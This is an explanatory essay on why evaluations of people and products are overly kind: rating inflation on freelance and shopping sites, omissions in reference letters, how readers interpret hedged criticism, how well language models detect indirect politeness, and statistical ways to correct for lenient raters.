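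Spoken comments may preserve more of the evaluator's judgement than numerical ratings do. In an experiment in *Evaluating Work* (Gutt, 2025), a dissertation at Paderborn University, people took tests of their interpersonal skills and then played an online escape game in teams of four or five. Afterwards they rated their teammates with numbers and in spoken comments, which a computer program turned into scores. These scores matched the test results more closely than the numerical ratings did, although both were lenient.

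In another experiment, evaluators watched two people work together on a picture-matching task and assessed them with numbers, written comments and spoken comments. Gutt and colleagues counted each person's errors. Across pairs, the assessments were uniformly positive and revealed little about who had done well. Within a pair, only the spoken comments reflected the difference in errors.

It makes sense that comparisons within a pair worked better. If an evaluator is generous to everybody, that generosity cancels out when we compare two people they assessed, but not when we compare people assessed by different evaluators. Evaluators could also use each person in the pair as a reference point for the other.

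Gutt suggests that speaking may make people reflect more and can preserve hesitations and first thoughts that a writer would delete. These are reasonable explanations, but the experiments did not test them. A laboratory task also lacks the pressures of a real appraisal. A manager who knows that an employee will hear the recording might soften spoken comments as much as written ones.

### Reference letters

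A referee can soften a letter by leaving things out, and the reader usually can't check. Penn State's *The Role of Criticism*, a guide for recommendation writers, cites a survey of psychologists who evaluate students for clinical work. Of those asked, 12.4% would not mention a known alcohol or drug abuse problem, and 43.2% would not mention known anxiety or depression. In the same survey, 116 psychologists who had recently read letters said writers seldom described negative characteristics.

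The two percentages measure different kinds of omission. A referee might leave out a student's depression because it seems private or irrelevant to the student's work, without softening any judgement. This is harder to argue for drug abuse in someone who will treat patients. The psychologists were also only saying what they would do, and some may have been unwilling to admit that they would hide a problem.

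Omissions are especially hard to detect because a referee who hides a problem and one who doesn't know about it write the same letter. Suppose one applicant in ten abuses alcohol or drugs. If every referee knew and 12.4% kept quiet, an applicant whose referee mentioned no such problem would have a 1.4% chance of having one. If only half of the referees knew, the chance would be 5.9%. Most of that remaining risk would come from referees who didn't know, so more candour would not remove it.

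*Telling by omission* studies how referees describe weaknesses when they include them, using 114 letters, averaging about 400 words, for applicants to a doctoral programme in English. It finds consistent patterns in how referees use words like "may" and "will" to hedge their predictions, and identifies common ways of softening negative information. Referees can hedge a prediction out of honest doubt, since nobody knows how a student will do in a doctorate. Despite its title, the paper can't count the problems that referees knew about and left out, because it studies only their letters.

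Experienced readers try to compensate by treating missing praise as criticism. The Penn State guide cites a study of letters for surgical training posts in which almost all readers took "If I can provide any additional information, please call" as a strong negative comment. Readers in other countries may interpret praise differently. When a Duke University professor called a student "outstanding" in a letter to a British university, the search committee telephoned to ask whether the letter was a forgery.

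Applicants also choose their referees, and few would choose someone who thinks badly of them. So even if every referee were completely frank, letters would be more favourable than the overall opinion of the applicant's teachers or colleagues.

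## Why do online ratings rise over time?

People often rate strangers they may never deal with again, such as a driver or a freelance programmer, and these ratings can be extremely high. Nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 earned five stars, and the median eBay seller had 100% positive feedback. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) cites both figures and shows that ratings in several online marketplaces started lower and rose.

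Their main data come from a site where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) identifies the site as oDesk. When a contract ends, the employer scores the worker from 1 to 5 on six aspects of the job and can add a written comment. The site combines the six scores into one. The average score rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%. Almost half of the rise in the average happened in 2007.

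Filippas and colleagues found that average ratings also rose on four other marketplaces: a rival freelance site, a home-rental site, a durable-goods rental site and a service that sends customers a nearby provider. In all five marketplaces, people rate other people, and the rating affects the rated person's future business.

A change in the mix of users or jobs doesn't seem to explain the rise on the freelance site. Scores rose in much the same way among first-time employers, new workers, cheap contracts, expensive contracts and the most common kinds of task. But the workers may have improved, as sellers on eBay seem to have done. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. *Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026) describes a study that found negative reviews then fell by half, even though buyers no longer had to fear retaliation. Disputes fell too, and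 the researchers concluded that sellers were providing better service.

### Written comments as a yardstick

Filippas and colleagues used the written comments to separate happier employers from lower standards. Their method has four steps.

1. Take comments from the earliest quarter of the data and train a program to predict each score from the words.
2. Run the program on later comments. This estimates the score that an early employer would have given with the same comment.
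3. Treat any rise in the predicted scores as a rise in satisfaction.
4. Treat the rest of the rise in the actual scores as inflation.

The actual quarterly average rose by 0.90 stars, from 3.96 to 4.86, while the predicted average rose by only 0.29, to 4.25. Filippas and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.61 stars, or 68% of the rise, to lower standards. When they trained the program on a larger set of comments from later years, the share was 57%. *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an earlier version of the research by Filippas and Horton, gave the share as "at least 35-45%".

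The calculation assumes that the comments themselves did not inflate. If employers who used to write "good" began to write "great" about the same work, the predicted scores would rise and we would mistake some of the inflation for greater satisfaction. Filippas and colleagues therefore regard their estimate of inflation as a minimum.

However, the method also assumes that comments track satisfaction exactly, and the estimate could be too high if they don't. Many comments are vague, so when satisfaction improves, the predicted score might rise only half as much as the actual score. If standards stayed the same and greater satisfaction added 0.90 stars to the actual score, the predicted score would then rise by only 0.45, and we would wrongly count the other 0.45 as inflation. If the comments captured only a third of any improvement, the whole gap could appear without any inflation. The predictions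 fitted the training comments well, but this doesn't show how well they would follow a change in satisfaction over nine years.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that this kind of error explains the whole gap. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. The site also began asking employers for private feedback, which it promised not to show to workers or other employers. About 15% said they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, but fewer than 4% gave a public score of 3 or less. Among those who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28% publicly gave 4 stars or more, while hardly anyone who gave positive feedback in private gave a low public score.

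Over nine months in 2014 and 2015, the average private score fell while the average public score for the same contracts rose. This is good evidence that standards for public scores were falling, and it doesn't depend on a program to interpret comments. How much of the long-term rise was inflation is much less certain.

### How generosity can feed on itself

Filippas and colleagues' explanation is that a bad rating costs the worker future income, and that some of this cost comes back to the employer as guilt or trouble with an angry worker. In their model, an employer who receives bad work gives an honest rating only if

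benefit of honesty ≥ share of the loss felt × worker's loss

The benefit an employer gets from rating honestly may simply be a preference for telling the truth. The cost of giving a bad rating is the share of the worker's loss that the employer feels, which differs between employers. An employer who feels 20% of a $10 loss bears a cost of $2. The worker's loss is the difference between what future employers will pay someone with a good rating and someone with a bad one. Those employers know how common generous ratings are and adjust for them, so the loss depends on how everyone else rates.

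An extended version of the model, in an appendix to the paper, shows how generosity can make a bad rating more damaging. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 good workers and 100 poor workers do one job each. The good workers do 80 jobs well and 20 disappointingly. The poor workers do 60 well, 20 disappointingly and 20 disastrously. A job done well is worth $100 to the employer, a disappointing one is worth nothing and a disaster costs $100. A good worker is therefore worth $80 per job on average, and a poor worker $40. Employers always praise good work and always report disasters, but some give disappointing work a good rating.

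| Employers who report disappointing work | Good ratings | Good workers among the well rated | Good workers among the badly rated | Loss from a bad rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 57% | 33% | $9.52 |
| Half | 80% | 56% | 25% | $12.50 |
| None | 90% | 56% | 0% | $22.22 |

A third of the people with bad ratings are good workers who had a bad day, if every employer is honest. But if nobody reports disappointing work, only disastrous work gets a bad rating, so future employers can be sure that the worker is poor, and the rating harms the worker more than twice as much.

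Suppose that honesty is worth $2 to each employer, and that employers are spread evenly between those who feel none of the worker's loss and those who feel 40% of it. Everyone starts out honest, so a bad rating costs a worker $9.52. Employers who feel more than 21% of that loss (about $2) become generous, which leaves just over half of employers honest. Their generosity raises the loss to about $12.30, so more employers become generous. The honest share falls to 41%, then 37%, and settles at about 35%. The share of good ratings rises from 70% to 80% in the first round and then slowly reaches 83%. Scores on the freelance site also rose quickly at first and then more slowly.

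In the basic version of the model, which has no disasters, each generous rating gives the next employer less reason to be generous. Suppose that half of the workers are good and succeed 80% of the time, while the others succeed 20% of the time. A bad rating then costs a worker $36 if all employers are honest but only about $18 if hardly any are, because a good rating no longer means much. Ratings still rise from an honest start, but for the bar to keep rising, some work must be so bad that employers report it whatever everyone else does. This is plausible for the freelance site, where just under 1% of contracts from 2014 to 2016 still received one star.

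Individual raters may also become more generous with practice. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) tested new rating questions on an online labour market and found no discernible inflation overall during the test. But clients who gave many ratings became more generous, by perhaps a full point after 100 ratings. Practice can't be the whole explanation on the site that Filippas and colleagues studied, because first-time employers there were also more generous in later years. They could presumably see what ratings were normal from the averages on workers' profiles.

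### When private scores became public

The freelance site accidentally tested the idea that consequences push scores up. After collecting private feedback for ten months, it announced in March 2015 that it would show each worker's average private score on their profile. The site updated the average only after five new scores, so workers usually could not tell which employer had given which score.

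This change helps separate fear from sympathy as motives for high scores. Employers were still nearly anonymous, so those who only feared an angry worker had little reason to change their scores, but those who didn't want to damage a worker's prospects now had a reason to raise them.

The private scores began to rise immediately, while the scores predicted from written comments hardly changed. In Filippas and colleagues' preferred analysis, which compares each employer's ratings before and after the change, the gap between actual and predicted scores widened by 0.07 points at once and by another 0.01 points a month, on a scale from 0 to 10. At that rate, it would have widened by 0.2 points after a year. The effect is small, but with more than half a million contracts it is clearly distinguishable from chance.

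The comparison with written comments makes it unlikely that employers were just happier with their workers. But the site changed the system for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group of employers whose scores remained private. Filippas and colleagues also point out that workers may have begun telling employers how much the private scores mattered, so some of the rise could reflect pressure from workers rather than sympathy for them. The test supports the claim that employers give higher scores when low ones do more harm, but it does not directly show that one employer's generosity makes the next employer more generous.

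### Why the score more than the text?

Wen concluded that ICLR reviewers' reports were kinder than their scores, but on the freelance site, scores rose more than comments. Filippas and colleagues suggest that scores rose more because they have more visible consequences. Employers see a worker's average score as soon as they open the profile, while the comments are harder to find and compare. A worker can also complain about four stars more easily than about a lukewarm tone.

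*Improving the service quality of cross-border e-commerce* makes a similar claim about the shopping site AliExpress, where sellers offer gifts and coupons. It says that buyers give five stars in return but write about their real experience in the comments, though it doesn't test this.

Wen found that ICLR reviewers inflate their reports more than their scores, even though area chairs rely on the scores to make decisions. The consequences for the person evaluated therefore can't be the only factor in which one people inflate. Reviewers may care more than customers do about getting the score right. A conference can't accept every paper, and an area chair may notice a reviewer who recommends a bad one. An employer who has finished with a freelancer gains very little from warning the next employer.

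Wen also measured something different from Filippas and colleagues. Wen compared text with scores at the same conference in the same year. Filippas and colleagues set the text equal to the scores at the start and measured how far they moved apart, so their method can't detect comments that were too kind from the beginning. Suppose an employer in 2007 thought some work deserved a 3, gave it a 3.7 and wrote a comment that a stranger would read as a 4.5. In 2016, another employer has the same opinion of similar work and writes the same comment, but gives the work a 4.8. The comment was much too kind in both years, but only the score inflated. Reviewers and customers may therefore both write kinder comments than they should, even though the two studies seem to contradict each other.

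### Customers who say nothing

Ratings can be too high even if every one is honest, because unhappy customers may not leave any. Sterner cites an estimate that buyers on eBay were satisfied with only 79% of transactions at a time when about 99% of feedback was positive. In another study of eBay, about 70% of traders left feedback. Combining these figures gives two extreme possibilities. If every rating was honest, about 88% of satisfied buyers left one but only 3% of dissatisfied buyers did. If satisfied and dissatisfied buyers were equally likely to leave a rating, about 95% of the dissatisfied buyers who left one rated the transaction positively. We can't determine from the ratings alone how much of the gap arose because dissatisfied buyers left no rating and how much because they left a positive one.

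Employers staying silent is a much less likely explanation for the results from the freelance site. Employers left feedback on 82% of contracts, and those who answered the private question had usually given a public score for the same job. An employer who gives a worker five stars in public but says in private that they would never rehire them has not stayed silent. Silence would also have to increase over time to make ratings rise. Employers who wrote comments gave higher scores than those who didn't, but this difference stayed about the same over the period.

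Some unhappy buyers speak up once somebody else has complained. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) studied negative eBay ratings that buyers had left by mistake and that eBay later removed. After a mistaken rating, the next buyers were more likely to rate the seller, and their ratings were more likely to be negative. In the researchers' explanation, people leave a rating when their experience has taught them something about the seller. A buyer who is almost certain that a seller is good may dismiss one late parcel as bad luck, but a buyer learns more from it when the seller's record is already in doubt. Some buyers may also have copied the earlier complaint.

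Missing reviews can also make ratings too low. Sterner cites a study of hotels in which very dissatisfied guests posted reviews more often than very satisfied ones, so we can't assume that missing reviews are always negative.

### Ratings of products

If people inflate ratings to avoid hurting someone, ratings of products should inflate less than ratings of people. *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market* (Janssen and Ribar, 2025) compared star ratings with review text in about 5.4 million English-language reviews on Vivino, an app for rating and buying wine. The average rating rose from 3.67 stars in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020. Ratings predicted from the text stayed at about 3.76, and a separate measure of the text's sentiment was also roughly flat.

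This rise is about a quarter as fast as the one on the freelance site, as we would expect if sympathy for the person rated causes much of the inflation. But it is hard to see why sympathy would cause any inflation on Vivino, where reviewers usually have no contact with the winemaker and many use the app just to keep notes on what they drink.

Ratings may rise because people imitate earlier ratings. Sterner describes an experiment on a social news site in which researchers gave some posts a positive first rating, which made later positive ratings 32% more likely. A negative first rating also attracted more negative ratings, but other users partly offset these with positive ones. If praise spreads more easily than criticism on Vivino too, ratings there could rise even if no one is trying to be kind.

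Some of the rise on Vivino may not be inflation. Janssen and Ribar collected at most the 100 most recent reviews of each wine, so their reviews from 2014 come disproportionately from wines that few people have reviewed since. Another study they cite found that popular wines tend to score higher, so this sampling may have lowered the early average. Many comments also contain little information about quality. A program could hardly detect a gradual improvement in a wine from a comment such as "Great with slow cooked lamb shanks".

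Ratings also rose among reviewers who had an audience. Janssen and Ribar treated users with at least five followers as experts and expected them to keep more consistent standards, but the experts' average rating rose by 0.20 stars, compared with 0.15 for everyone else. Between the first and last months, however, the increase was 0.22 stars for experts and 0.25 for the others, so neither group's ratings clearly rose more.

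The ratings of an individual business can fall over time. Potamias (2012), in *The warm-start bias of Yelp ratings*, found that a business's first review on Yelp averaged 4.1 stars and its 20th only 3.69. *The Groupon Effect on Yelp Ratings* (2012) found a similar decline in the early reviews of Yelp businesses. Early customers may be people who were especially likely to enjoy the place. Ratings across a whole site can still inflate while this happens. Suppose that restaurants opening this year start at 4.3 stars and fall to 3.9, while those that opened five years ago started at 4.0 and fell to 3.6. The newer restaurants are rated 0.3 stars higher at the same stage, which may mean that standards across the site have slipped.

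Star ratings can also be a poor guide to which products succeed. Marginal Revolution's *How to extract information from on-line reviews* (2021) reproduces the abstract of a study by Matthew Rocklage, Derek Rucker and Loran Nordgren, who use the term "positivity problem" for the difficulty of picking out successes among so many positive ratings. They tried to predict box-office revenue for nearly 2,400 films, sales of 1.6 million books, how many new followers brands gained after Super Bowl commercials, and reservations at more than 1,000 restaurants. Star ratings were unreliable predictors, but products whose reviews used more emotional language consistently did better.

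Emotional language differs from positive language. "A skilfully made film" and "I adored this film" are both favourable, but the second shows more feeling. When almost everything gets four or five stars, the amount of feeling in the text may separate products that the stars do not. But Rocklage and colleagues predicted popularity rather than reviewers' private opinions. Someone can calmly judge a difficult novel to be a masterpiece even if few people will buy it. Emotional reviews might also persuade people to buy, and so partly cause the success they predict.

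### How much can buyers still learn?

If inflation raises every score by the same amount, buyers who know that amount can correct for it, but they can't recover the differences between workers that are lost when scores pile up at five stars. To measure this loss, Filippas and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between workers. The share fell from 68% in 2007 to 30% in 2016. They treat the rest of the variation as noise, but this interpretation depends on workers' abilities being as spread out in 2016 as in 2007. If the worst workers had left the site, the remaining ones would be more alike, and their scores would differ less even if ratings were perfectly accurate.

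The calculation may also exaggerate the decline. It compares each worker's scores with that worker's own average for the quarter, and an average of only two scores is fairly close to both. If workers did more jobs per quarter in later years, the unexplained share would rise even if the ratings were just as accurate. Filippas and colleagues got similar results when they changed the minimum number of jobs, so this problem is less of a concern but still possible.

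Hui and colleagues found that buyers can learn quickly from biased ratings. They built a model of eBay in which sellers are either high or low quality and buyers are more willing to report good experiences than bad ones. They fitted the model to data on sellers who joined in 2011, and used a survey of online shoppers to estimate how often each kind of seller provides a good experience. In their simulations, buyers could correctly identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time after 25 transactions, when the seller had about 17 ratings.

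An invented example shows why this is possible. Suppose good sellers satisfy 90% of buyers and poor sellers 40%, and 80% of satisfied buyers leave a rating but only 20% of dissatisfied ones do. If the ratings are honest, good sellers get 97% positive ratings and poor sellers 73%. Both numbers look high, but after 17 ratings the average poor seller has between four and five negative ratings, while the average good seller has fewer than one. A buyer who avoided every seller with two or more negative ratings would wrongly trust about 3% of the poor sellers and wrongly avoid about 8% of the good ones.

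When buyers are reluctant to complain, each complaint is more informative, as long as other buyers know how rare complaints are. Hui and colleagues estimate that buyers would learn even faster if eBay could make everyone leave a rating, and almost as fast if it encouraged dissatisfied buyers to speak up.

These results don't show that inflation on the freelance site was harmless. Hui and colleagues model only two types of seller, and telling a good seller from a bad one is easier than telling an excellent programmer from a competent one when both have five stars. Their model also keeps buyers' reluctance to complain constant, but standards on the freelance site changed over the years, so an employer who compares one worker's average from 2008 with another's from 2015 needs to know how much they changed. The number of ratings also matters. A busy eBay seller may complete 25 transactions in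 a week, but a programmer who takes on month-long projects would need about two years, and employers have to decide whether to hire that programmer long before then.

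## Can the real judgement be recovered from polite text?

Experienced readers don't take polite evaluations literally. The Toronto researchers who studied hedging in residents' reports also tested whether doctors could tell strong residents from weak ones by the comments alone. They recruited 24 internal medicine specialists from outside the programme and had four of them rank each set of 15 or 16 first-year residents.

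The researchers measured agreement with a reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1:

reliability = variance between residents / (variance between residents + variance from disagreement / number of readers)

When four readers ranked residents from a full year of comments, their average ranking had a reliability of 0.85 for one year's residents and 0.91 for the next year's. A single reader's ranking had a reliability of 0.60 and 0.73. A reliability of 0.60 means that the variance from disagreement between readers is two-thirds as large as the variance between residents. Averaging four readers' rankings divides the variance from disagreement by four, which raises the reliability to about 0.86.

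If the rankings roughly follow a bell curve, two readers with a reliability of 0.60 would put a random pair of residents in the same order about 70% of the time. Two sets of four readers, with a reliability of 0.85, would agree on about 82% of pairs. Readers also didn't need much text. From each resident's first three reports alone, a single reader's reliability was 0.66 for the first group of residents and 0.60 for the second, so a full year of comments improved consistency for only one group.

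### Agreement is not accuracy

All four readers saw the same comments, so a misleading comment could mislead them all. If supervisors write warmly about sociable residents and briefly about a quiet one whom they privately consider excellent, all four readers could agree that the quiet resident is weak. Reliability sets only an upper limit on accuracy. With a reliability of 0.85, the correlation between the average ranking and the supervisors' real judgements can't exceed 0.92 (the square root of 0.85), but it could be zero.

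Ginsburg, Kogan and colleagues (2020) warn in *Taken out of context* of hazards in interpreting written assessment comments. A phrase like "works hard" could be a compliment, or a hint that effort is the best thing about the resident. To tell which, a reader would want to know how the same supervisor describes other residents and who was going to read the report.

Some evidence suggests that comments contain real information about performance. *Warnings in early narrative assessment that might predict performance in residency* identifies explicit and implied themes in comments from the first six months of training. These themes appeared in comments on residents who later received lower entrustment ratings, which show how far supervisors trust a resident to work independently. This is better evidence than agreement between readers, but a stricter test would be to use the same themes to predict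 new residents' ratings.

### Is "possibly" polite or uncertain?

Writers hedge to be polite or because they are unsure, and readers can mistake one for the other. They may then miss a criticism that was softened out of politeness, or read a tentative criticism as firmer than the writer intended.

Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, asked 810 adults in France to imagine a family doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and "possibly" from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, then said whether they thought the doctor was unsure or breaking the news tactfully. The table gives the average probability that participants thought fitted best.

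| Participants who thought the doctor was | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 57% | 55% |
| Being tactful | 71% | 74% |
| Either (everyone) | 59% | 67% |

Only 17% of people thought the doctor was being tactful about insomnia, but 60% thought so about deafness. This difference accounts for most of the gap between the overall average probabilities. If 60% had thought the doctor was being tactful about insomnia too, the average probability for insomnia would have been about 65%. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions gave almost the same probability to each.

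Participants chose an interpretation after giving their probabilities, so some may have picked "tactful" to explain a high number. The doctor was fictional, so we can't say which group was right. But a real doctor who is simply unsure about deafness would alarm patients who assume the doctor is being tactful.

People interpret a hedged criticism as more certain than a neutral statement with the same hedge. *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2005) tested 112 students in Leeds on neutral predictions, such as a snowstorm in Scotland, and on criticisms and impositions, such as "You have made a big mistake". The median student took "probably" to mean 66% in the neutral sentences and 85% in the criticisms and impositions. For "possibly", the figures were 55% and 74%. However, all the criticisms and impositions were about the listener and none of the neutral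 sentences were, so politeness may not explain the whole difference.

Listeners don't always correct enough for politeness. Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009), in *When some is actually all*, asked 53 students to imagine that a member of their poetry club had told them "Some people hated your poem". Of these, 58% ruled out that everyone had hated it. When the sentence was "Some people loved your poem", 83% ruled out that everyone had loved it. Many listeners therefore allowed for politeness, but more than half would have been wrong if the whole club had hated the poem.

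In a second experiment, with 120 students in Durham, listeners reinterpreted "some people hated" in this way only when the phrase described something they had done themselves. When it described a restaurant's chilli or a trip that someone else had organised, the change was small and not statistically significant. A reader may therefore need to interpret the same words differently in a report to the author and a report to the editor.

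These experiments show how listeners adjust, but not whether they adjust by the right amount. To judge that, we would also need to know what speakers privately believed when they said "possibly". *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* points out that almost all earlier research on politeness and uncertainty had studied listeners.

### Language models and indirect criticism

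*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model could identify Brown and Levinson's politeness strategies in 135 replies. The replies came from Zhao and Hawkins's dataset, in which people and language models give feedback on poems, recitals and other performances. The model recognised all 31 blunt replies but only one of the 14 that the dataset labels as hints.

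Li and colleagues attribute this to the labellers knowing what the speaker really thought. If the speaker privately gives a recital 0 out of 3, "It was interesting" is clearly an understatement. The model received the remark without the rating, and the remark alone gives no good reason to prefer that reading to a literal one. Knowing the rating therefore made the task look easier than it was.

This explanation is plausible, but the labels are debatable. Zhao and Hawkins, who corrected labels drafted by language models, warn that other researchers could label many cases differently. For example, they treated negation as a hint in some contexts and as a friendly way to avoid disagreement in others. There were also only 14 hints, so the model's true success rate could be as high as about a third.

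Naming a strategy is also different from recovering a judgement. A model might label "It was interesting" as a compliment and still correctly guess that the speaker gave the recital a 1. A more useful test would hide the ratings and ask both people and models to guess them.

Some hints may not contain enough information for any reader to recover the real judgement. Li and colleagues also had a language model rewrite accusations from Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden enemies. In one hint, the claim that another player "looks like a wolf" became "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means." Two researchers both thought the meaning had survived in only one of 13 hints, compared with 12 of 13 rewrites that used negative politeness, such as hedging. They often disagreed, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the difference is large.

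Models can also correct for politeness that isn't there. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts agreed with a language model about plain signs of politeness like "please" and "thank you", but thought it often overrated phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" as signs of politeness. Such a model could mistake a reviewer's real doubt for a firm criticism worded politely.

*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that larger models come closer to human readings of implied meaning, and newer models are much better at some of these tasks. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on dialogue from the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. In one scene, a consort congratulates a rival on conceiving within a few days, which sounds kind but hints that the Emperor is not the father. Asked whether a line was sincerely polite, mockingly polite or openly rude,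 GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash were right 90% of the time, compared with 63% for the older GPT-4o.

Identifying exactly what a speaker meant was harder. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, chose the right intention from four options 76% of the time. Some models may have recognised the drama, since Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy fell from 68% to 58% when the researchers changed the characters' names in a subset of the questions.

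A short excerpt from an expert's commentary on the line raised the accuracy of another model, Gemma-4-31B, from 66% to 85%. This doesn't show how much background information would help in practice, because the correct answers came from the same commentary. The full scene, which reveals less about the answer, added only about 4 percentage points.

Results on everyday English look far worse. Chun, Sussman and colleagues (*CEI*, 2026) wrote 300 scenarios containing remarks such as "That's certainly one approach", and asked seven models to choose the speaker's main emotion from eight options. The models reached 25% accuracy, compared with 54% for what the researchers call human majority agreement. Asking the models to reason step by step made no meaningful difference.

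But the correct answers are often doubtful. All three human annotators agreed on only 14% of the scenarios. In one scenario where they disagreed, a person whose sibling keeps skipping their turn to cook says "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go". One annotator chose sadness, one surprise and one joy. The official answer is sadness, so a model that chose surprise would be marked wrong even though a trained annotator chose it too. The low scores therefore partly reflect how hard it is to tell from some remarks what the speaker feels.

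Neither benchmark directly tests how well models read evaluations. The consorts disguise hostility rather than the disappointment a kind reviewer would hide, and someone can feel sad about a draft without thinking it is bad. Current models are probably better at detecting that a remark is indirect than at estimating how negative the opinion behind it is.

### Warning signs in residents' reports

Simpler programs search for words that predict trouble. In *Detection of Residents With Progress Issues Using a Keyword–Specific Algorithm*, Tremblay, Carmichael and colleagues studied 41,618 reports on 3,292 residents at Université Laval in Quebec. Supervisors had rated 145 of these residents as failing or in difficulty at least once. The researchers built a set of rules that counted key words to flag residents who might be struggling.

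The rules flagged all 145 struggling residents, along with 477 others, so only 23% of the flags were correct. Still, a flag raised the chance that a resident was struggling from about 4% to 23%, which could help a programme director decide whose file to read. Some of the 477 may also have been struggling, with no supervisor willing to say so in the rating.

However, Tremblay and colleagues tuned the rules to catch every struggling resident and tested them on the same residents, so the perfect detection rate would probably not hold elsewhere. They also couldn't say how early the warnings came. If a comment came from the same form as the failing grade, the program might be detecting an explanation of the failure rather than an early sign of it.

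One rule treated two or more uses of "interested" in a resident's reports as a bad sign. In a group of 46 family medicine residents, it flagged 16, including all three who were struggling. "Interested" may be a code word, but a random choice of 16 residents would include all three about 4% of the time, and a program that tries many words and cutoffs will find some patterns like this by luck.

High overall accuracy can also be misleading. *Harnessing Natural Language Processing to Support Decisions Around Workplace-Based Assessment* (Yilmaz, Jurado Nunez and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to predict from a comment whether a resident in emergency medicine had received a high rating (6 or 7 out of 7) or a lower one. The best version was right 87% of the time, but always guessing "high" would have been equally accurate, because the test included 484 high ratings and only 72 lower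 ones. That version identified only 4% of the lower ratings, and a version that used single words identified 14%. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that such programs can accurately identify underperforming residents.

The program had a harder task than the Toronto doctors. It worked from single comments, which averaged 17 words, while the doctors read several reports on each resident. Random differences in wording partly cancel out when a reader combines comments from several supervisors.

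### Separating generous raters from good work

Statistical methods can correct for some kindness without interpreting any words. The simplest model treats each score as

score = quality + rater's leniency + noise

The score can be a number on a form or the tone of a text. Suppose Carla scores drafts A and B, and Dev scores draft C. We ignore noise for now.

| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
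| Carla | 8 | 6 | – |
| Dev | – | – | 5 |

C is the worst draft if Carla and Dev are equally lenient, but the best if Dev is 4 points stricter, because Carla would then have given it a 9. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, since adding any number to Dev's leniency and subtracting it from C's quality leaves every score unchanged. We therefore can't determine which explanation is right from these three scores, however we analyze them.

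Suppose Dev also scores draft B and gives it a 4. Carla gave it a 6, so Dev is 2 points stricter. Carla would have given C a 7, which places it between A and B. If Carla and Dev had no draft in common but each shared one with a third reviewer, we could still compare them through that reviewer, though the errors from each comparison would add up.

One shared draft is not enough to compare two evaluators' leniency when their scores are noisy. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimated difference in leniency has a standard error of about 1.4 points with one shared draft and 0.5 with eight.

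Shared drafts also show only how lenient reviewers are relative to each other. If Carla and Dev both add 2 points out of kindness, the difference between their scores stays the same. Statistical correction can therefore make scores fairer to the authors while leaving every score too high.

An editor who can't have reviewers score the same drafts could assign drafts at random and subtract each reviewer's average from that reviewer's scores. This works when reviewers handle many drafts, because the average quality of each reviewer's drafts should then be similar. But if each reviewer has only four drafts and quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average quality of two reviewers' drafts will typically differ by about 1.4 points by chance, and the editor will mistake this for a difference in leniency.

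### When raters use the scale differently

Subtracting each reviewer's average score also fails when reviewers differ in how much their scores rise with quality. Suppose Carla's scores equal the true quality, while Dev's equal 5 plus half the quality. If each reviews many drafts with an average quality of 5, Carla's average score is 5 and Dev's is 7.5.

Carla gives a draft worth 3 a score of 3, which is 2 points below her average. Dev gives a draft worth 2 a score of 6, only 1.5 points below his. Subtracting each person's average from their scores ranks the worse draft higher, because Dev shrinks the differences between drafts and the subtraction doesn't restore them.

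Dividing by each reviewer's standard deviation would fix this example. If quality has a standard deviation of 2, Carla's scores also have a standard deviation of 2 and Dev's have 1. The corrected scores are then −1 for Carla's draft and −1.5 for Dev's, which puts the drafts in the right order. But this assumes that both reviewers saw similar ranges of quality and that their scores rise linearly with quality. If Dev gives a 6 to everything worth less than 5, no formula can tell those drafts apart from their scores.

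*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) considers an extreme case in which each reviewer may distort the scale in any way, and nobody knows how. Two reviewers each score a different item, assigned at random. The question is whether any method can identify the better item more often than a coin toss would.

Perhaps surprisingly, the real judgement can be partly recovered from the scores, as long as each reviewer would give the better item a higher score. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item a 9 and the worse one an 8, a strict reviewer would give them a 4 and a 2, and each reviewer scores only one item. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, it scores 9 and the worse one scores 2. If the strict reviewer gets it, it scores 4 and the worse one scores 8. With items assigned at random, always picking the higher score would be right half the time.

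But the gap is 7 points when the higher score goes to the better item and only 4 when it goes to the worse one. The first gap minus the second always equals the sum of the differences that each reviewer sees between the items, here 1 + 2, and both are positive. We can therefore do better by trusting larger gaps more. If we pick the higher score with a probability of 50% plus 5 percentage points for each point of the gap, we will be right 85% of the time when the gap is 7 and 30% when it is 4, or 57.5% on average. This is a small improvement, so shared items or candid judgements are still far more useful.

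All of these methods assume that a reviewer treats everyone alike. In the British manufacturing data described earlier, supervisors' views of individual employees accounted for more of the variation in ratings than their general leniency did. Subtracting a supervisor's average would not remove favouritism towards one employee.

### Calibrating on candid judgements

We can correct for the kindness that reviewers share only if we have some judgements without it. An organisation could ask a random sample of reviewers for a confidential rating as well as the usual report, then use the pairs to learn how tone relates to judgement. It could then use that relationship to estimate the reviewers' judgements in the remaining reports.

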